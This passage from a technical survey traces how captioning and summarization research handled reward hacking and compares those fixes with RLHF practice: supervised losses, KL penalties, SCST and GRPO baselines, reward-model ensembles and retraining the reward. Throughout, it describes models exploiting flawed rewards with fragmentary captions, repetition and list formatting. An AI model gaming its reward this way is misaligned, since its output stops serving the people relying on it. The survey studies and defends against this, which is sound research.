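The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE scores and by far the lowest readability. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps". The mixed model, which was also trained on the supervised loss, kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated it slightly above the supervised model. Its summary of the same article is more fluent, but it wrongly describes Button as someone's "team mate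 in the 11 races in Bahrain".

The supervised loss has a weight of only 0.0016. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy one on a ROUGE scale from 0 to 1, the SCST update for each sampled word has a weight of about 0.05, roughly 30 times that of the supervised update. The supervised loss can still matter because its updates always favour human wording, while SCST's updates change direction from sample to sample and partly cancel.

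*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports a better model trained with a more sensible metric and a lower γ, which gives the supervised loss more weight. A better reward might be expected to need less help from supervised training, not more. However, γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so its value is hard to interpret.

In captioning, adding a supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loss did not always prevent captions from ending mid-phrase. Li and colleagues, who had described the "with a" endings as reward hacking, trained a model on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE. Its caption for one photograph was "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". When they added a supervised loss, the caption ended "and a sink and a".

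They argue that the two losses pull the parameters in different directions, so a step along the sum may suit neither. Their alternative uses meta-learning, which looks for parameters that can adapt quickly to several tasks:

1. From the current parameters, the program takes one trial step that reduces the supervised loss and a separate trial step that raises the reward.
2. It computes each loss's gradient at the end of that loss's own trial step.
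3. It adds the two gradients, giving the supervised one a weight of 0.1, and applies the result to the original parameters.

The bathroom caption now ended "and a sink and a shower".

| Training | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 110.2 | 55.6% |
| Reward only | 120.4 | 38.9% |
| Sum of the losses | 119.3 | 42.6% |
| Meta-learning | 121.0 | 56.9% |

The last column partly measures what the model was trained to do. Li and colleagues ranked pictures by how probable each one made the caption, and their supervised loss raises the probability of a human caption for its own picture and lowers it for other pictures. The summed version used the same loss, though, so the improvement from 42.6% to 56.9% seems to come from how they combined the losses. They reported no human ratings and didn't count the bad endings that remained.

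The best-known version in RLHF is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the InstructGPT models. While training on the learned reward, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary text from its original training data. They wanted to solve a different problem, which was that RLHF had made the model worse at standard tests such as translation and answering questions about a passage. Adding the text reduced this decline and worked better than a larger KL penalty. But ordinary web text doesn't show a model what a good reply looks like, so it is weak protection against a flawed reward.

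A supervised loss also preserves only what its training texts contain. Olmo lost most of its variety during supervised training, and more of that training would not have restored it.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty came to RLHF from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques and colleagues trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. A KL term kept it close to the original network so that it didn't forget what it had learned from real melodies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* credits Jaques and colleagues for the idea, and Stiennon and colleagues later used it for summarization.

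Captioning adopted the KL penalty later, with Yu and colleagues using one in 2022 when they trained GPT-2 to describe pictures. Before that, the nearest equivalent in captioning was Guo and colleagues' small language model, which ruled out improbable next words. A KL penalty discourages such words but doesn't forbid them. In 2025, Liang listed the lack of a KL penalty among SCST's weaknesses.

A rough calculation suggests that a penalty could have discouraged nonsense endings such as "motion stance ear stance", which appeared in some captions from the model trained on CLIPScore. If the supervised model gave one of these words a probability of 1 in 100,000 and training raised it to one half, the log-ratio would be about 10.8 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for that one word would be 0.11, more than the 0.10 that training had added to the whole CLIPScore. A penalty should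 also have discouraged "with a" endings, since supervised models hardly ever stopped there.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than early stopping. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) calls it crucial because optimizing a reward model without it makes the text less coherent. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect on their gold score as stopping earlier.

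Both can be right, as an idealised version of training shows. Suppose the log-probability of each output $y$ rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for a time $t$, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β when $t=1/\beta$. Training with that penalty settles at this policy, while training without a penalty passes through it and continues.

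In the earlier example with dull, good and exploiting outputs, average true quality would be 0.94 with a β of 0.25 and −0.96 with a β of 0.05. A penalty therefore prevents incoherent text only if it's strong enough, and choosing its strength requires the same independent measure of quality as choosing when to stop training. Real training doesn't follow this ideal path exactly, so the penalty may matter more in practice, as it seemed to when Singhal and colleagues rewarded a model only for length.

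How the KL penalty is applied can affect answer length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that PPO subtracts a penalty at every token, so the total grows with the answer and may discourage long ones. If each token adds 0.01 nats and β is 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens loses 0.1 in reward and one of 1,000 tokens loses 1.0. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss and, in its original form, averages it over the answer's tokens, so both answers get the same penalty. That suits long mathematical reasoning, but it removes a deterrent to padding. The deterrent was small, because Singhal and colleagues' models wrote longer answers under PPO's version too.

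Some recent systems leave the penalty out. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory, since computing it requires a second copy of the model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training on mathematics problems, where a rule-based program checks the answers. SCST also used a fixed rule as the reward and no penalty. A check for the right answer is much harder to satisfy with nonsense than CIDEr is, but without a penalty, there is one less limit on how far the model can exploit any flaw in the check.

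### From the greedy caption to the group average

The baseline is where captioning research and current language model training are most alike. For output $i$ with reward $r_i$, SCST multiplies the gradient by

$$A_i=r_i-r(\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's greedy output. ReMax, a method for RLHF from 2023, uses the same formula. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its name combines REINFORCE with "argmax", the operation that picks the most probable word.

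Leave-one-out REINFORCE samples $G$ outputs for the same input and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

GRPO compares each output with the average of the whole group, $\bar r$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Suppose a model's greedy caption scores 1.00 on CIDEr-D and four sampled captions score 1.10, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70.

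| Sample's score | SCST and ReMax | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +1.37 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −1.37 |

The greedy caption beats most samples here, so SCST makes three of the four less likely. The other two methods raise the better half and lower the worse half. They are closely related, because

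$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\Big).$$

Up to a constant factor, GRPO's advantage is the leave-one-out advantage divided by $s$. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this division adds a small bias to the gradient.

Captioning researchers used the leave-one-out baseline four years before Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) took it from a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende and sampled five captions per picture. The gradients were less noisy than SCST's, and a Transformer's CIDEr score rose from 126.6 to 129.6. In a more careful test with five starting points and an older model, the average score rose only from 127.3 to 127.9. Luo didn't have people rate the captions.

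Ahmadian and colleagues instead credit a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues, and cite neither Luo nor SCST. They argue that PPO's extra components suit models that start from random parameters, whereas a language model can already produce roughly the right text. After the first token of a reply, their supervised model put about 60% of the probability on a single token at each step.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to reference texts, in one summarisation task and two versions of a dialogue task.

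| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Length may account for part of the largest gap. With the Llama model, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and the leave-one-out answers averaged 60.6, and language model judges may favour longer answers. Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study overoptimization, so their results show that a simpler method can optimize a reward well, but they do not show that it makes a flawed reward safer.

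*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training PPO's value model, a network that predicts future reward and is about as large as the policy. Training instead used 64 sampled answers to each question. SCST had avoided such a network eight years earlier.

Liang brought the idea back to captioning in 2025 by comparing GRPO with SCST. Besides the gain on COCO, GRPO did better on Flickr8k, a dataset of only 8,000 images, with a CIDEr of 38.3 against 36.6 for SCST. SCST lowered METEOR and SPICE slightly below the supervised model's scores, while GRPO raised both. Liang also reports that validation scores sometimes dropped sharply with SCST but not with GRPO.

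The baseline may not be the reason, because Liang's GRPO also used five samples per picture instead of one, limited the size of each update and added a KL penalty. Liang argues that GRPO makes captions more diverse, but the paper measures neither diversity nor bad endings.

SCST's greedy baseline has also carried over from captioning to a language model. *CoRoVA* (2025), a code-completion system, cites SCST and favours its baseline over GRPO because the baseline doesn't require computing gradients for several samples per input.

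### Why a baseline can't fix a reward

A baseline makes training steadier because it removes the part of the reward that all outputs for an input have in common. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out which baseline leaves the least noise. Without a KL penalty, it is

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y)\rVert^2\,r(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y)\rVert^2\big]},$$

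an average reward in which outputs count for more if they would move the parameters further. On mathematics problems, it gave a language model higher accuracy than the standard baselines did.

Even this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. A policy gradient with any valid baseline still maximises the expected proxy reward, including the part that comes from a flaw in the proxy.

Without the end-of-sequence marker, "a dog on a couch" scored 3.90 and the fragment ending in "with a" scored 4.69. If greedy decoding produces the complete caption, SCST gives the fragment an advantage of +0.79. If the two captions are the only samples, leave-one-out gives the fragment +0.79 and the complete caption −0.79, and GRPO gives them +1 and −1. All three methods make the fragment more likely, and a less noisy gradient may only speed this up.

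Steadier training can still prevent a different kind of damage, such as the sudden drops in metric scores that Liang saw with SCST, but metric scores rise during reward hacking.

### Mixing metrics and ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to combine rewards in the hope that an exploit of one will score badly on another. SPIDEr adds CIDEr to SPICE, and Li and colleagues used the same two metrics. Compared with training on CIDEr alone, training on the sum raised SPICE from 21.0 to 21.3 and lowered CIDEr from 120.9 to 120.4. Li and colleagues thought SPICE would penalize fragments, but their model trained on the sum still wrote "a sink in a". The extra words probably barely change the SPICE score, so the sum rises with CIDEr.

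In RLHF, the usual version is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Training can use the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest one. Suppose three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
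| Exploit that fools one model | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Averaging the three models' scores ranks both exploits above the good answer. Using the lowest score puts the exploit that inflates only one model's score below the good answer, but not the exploit that inflates all three.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality, as Gao and colleagues had. Cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores, such as taking the lowest, practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

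*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final training on comparisons. But even the better ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. For example, the policy learned to format its answers as lists, which every member scored too highly.

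The metrics in a captioning mixture can differ more than the members of an ensemble, because people designed them to measure different things. This difference helps only if at least one metric detects the exploit. Luo, Price and colleagues' captions containing "a sunset of a sunset" show how similar networks can miss the same exploit, since the captions also did well with a second network of the same design.

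Mixtures have a further problem, which is that the reward with the largest differences dominates. BalCapRL dealt with this by standardising each reward before adding them. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe the same approach in a method for image generators called Multi-GRPO:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\bar r^{(k)}}{s^{(k)}}.$$

But standardising can also magnify trivial differences in each reward, as it does when GRPO uses only one.

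In recent captioning work, the most useful combinations of rewards include one that measures something the others don't. In VCap's 2026 experiment, factuality rose only when the reward included a separate check for correctness. Combining several graders that all missed false details would not have raised it.

### Repairing the reward

When the reward is a formula, people can find the flaw and patch it, as they did with the end-of-sequence marker and DCASE's fluency penalty. The patch keeps working for as long as the formula stays in use, but it covers only the flaw that someone noticed. Paulus and colleagues similarly prevented their program from writing the same three-word sequence twice, because human summaries almost never repeat one. The model trained on ROUGE alone still produced its string of broken sentences.

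A learned reward can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code, so researchers retrain it on the bad outputs it scored highly. Ma and colleagues did this once for CLIPScore, and Chaffin and colleagues retrained their discriminator at every training step. Nobody had to label the captions, because the researchers assumed that a human caption is better than one from an exploiting model. That is nearly always true when the exploiting model writes gibberish.

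That assumption becomes risky as models improve. People preferred some models' summaries to the human-written ones, so a reward model that always ranked human text higher would learn the wrong lesson. RLHF therefore needs people to compare the new outputs:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. People compare them.
3. The reward model trains on the new comparisons, usually together with old ones.
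4. The policy trains on the updated reward model, and the cycle repeats.

If the policy has found an exploit, that exploit now appears in the comparisons, and raters can reject it. The old comparisons matter because a reward model trained only on recent outputs might start to favour an exploit the policy had already abandoned.

In 2019, five years before Ma and colleagues repaired CLIPScore, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* collected new comparisons during training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They report that fresh feedback improved both the data and the models.

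New feedback can correct only what raters notice. The summarisation models from 2019 mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. More comparisons from the same raters would have reinforced the copying.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of its training method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers, mixed with 10% older data. It doesn't mention new human comparisons, so whether retraining fixes the reward model depends on where the new labels come from. After each round, the current policy also becomes the reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round but not in total.

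In 2026, Motwani and colleagues changed the grading criteria during training instead of collecting new human judgments. The stories improved, but the method also replaced single scores with pairwise comparisons, so the changing criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

### Inherited, reinvented or left behind

In the table, "documented" means a later paper credits the earlier work, and "resemblance" means the methods are similar but no such credit is known.

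| Remedy | Captioning and related work | Language models | What happened | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss beside the reward | Paulus and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Pretraining text in InstructGPT | Reinvented for a different purpose | Resemblance |
| KL penalty | Absent from SCST | Standard in RLHF, now sometimes dropped | Inherited from music generation, then adopted in captioning | Documented |
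| Greedy baseline | SCST | ReMax; *CoRoVA* | Inherited directly by *CoRoVA* | Documented for *CoRoVA*; same formula in ReMax |
| Average of other samples as baseline | Luo | Ahmadian and colleagues; GRPO | Reinvented | Resemblance; Luo and Ahmadian and colleagues credit different sources |
| Several rewards at once | SPIDEr | Reward model ensembles | Reinvented | Resemblance |
| Patch to a formula | End-of-sequence marker in CIDEr-D | No direct equivalent for learned rewards | Left behind | None |
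| Limit on word sequences | Guo and colleagues' n-gram constraint | The KL penalty discourages improbable words | Left behind in its strict form | Resemblance |
| Retraining the reward on new outputs | Ma and colleagues' repaired CLIPScore | Renewed human feedback | Developed separately, with the RLHF version first | Resemblance |
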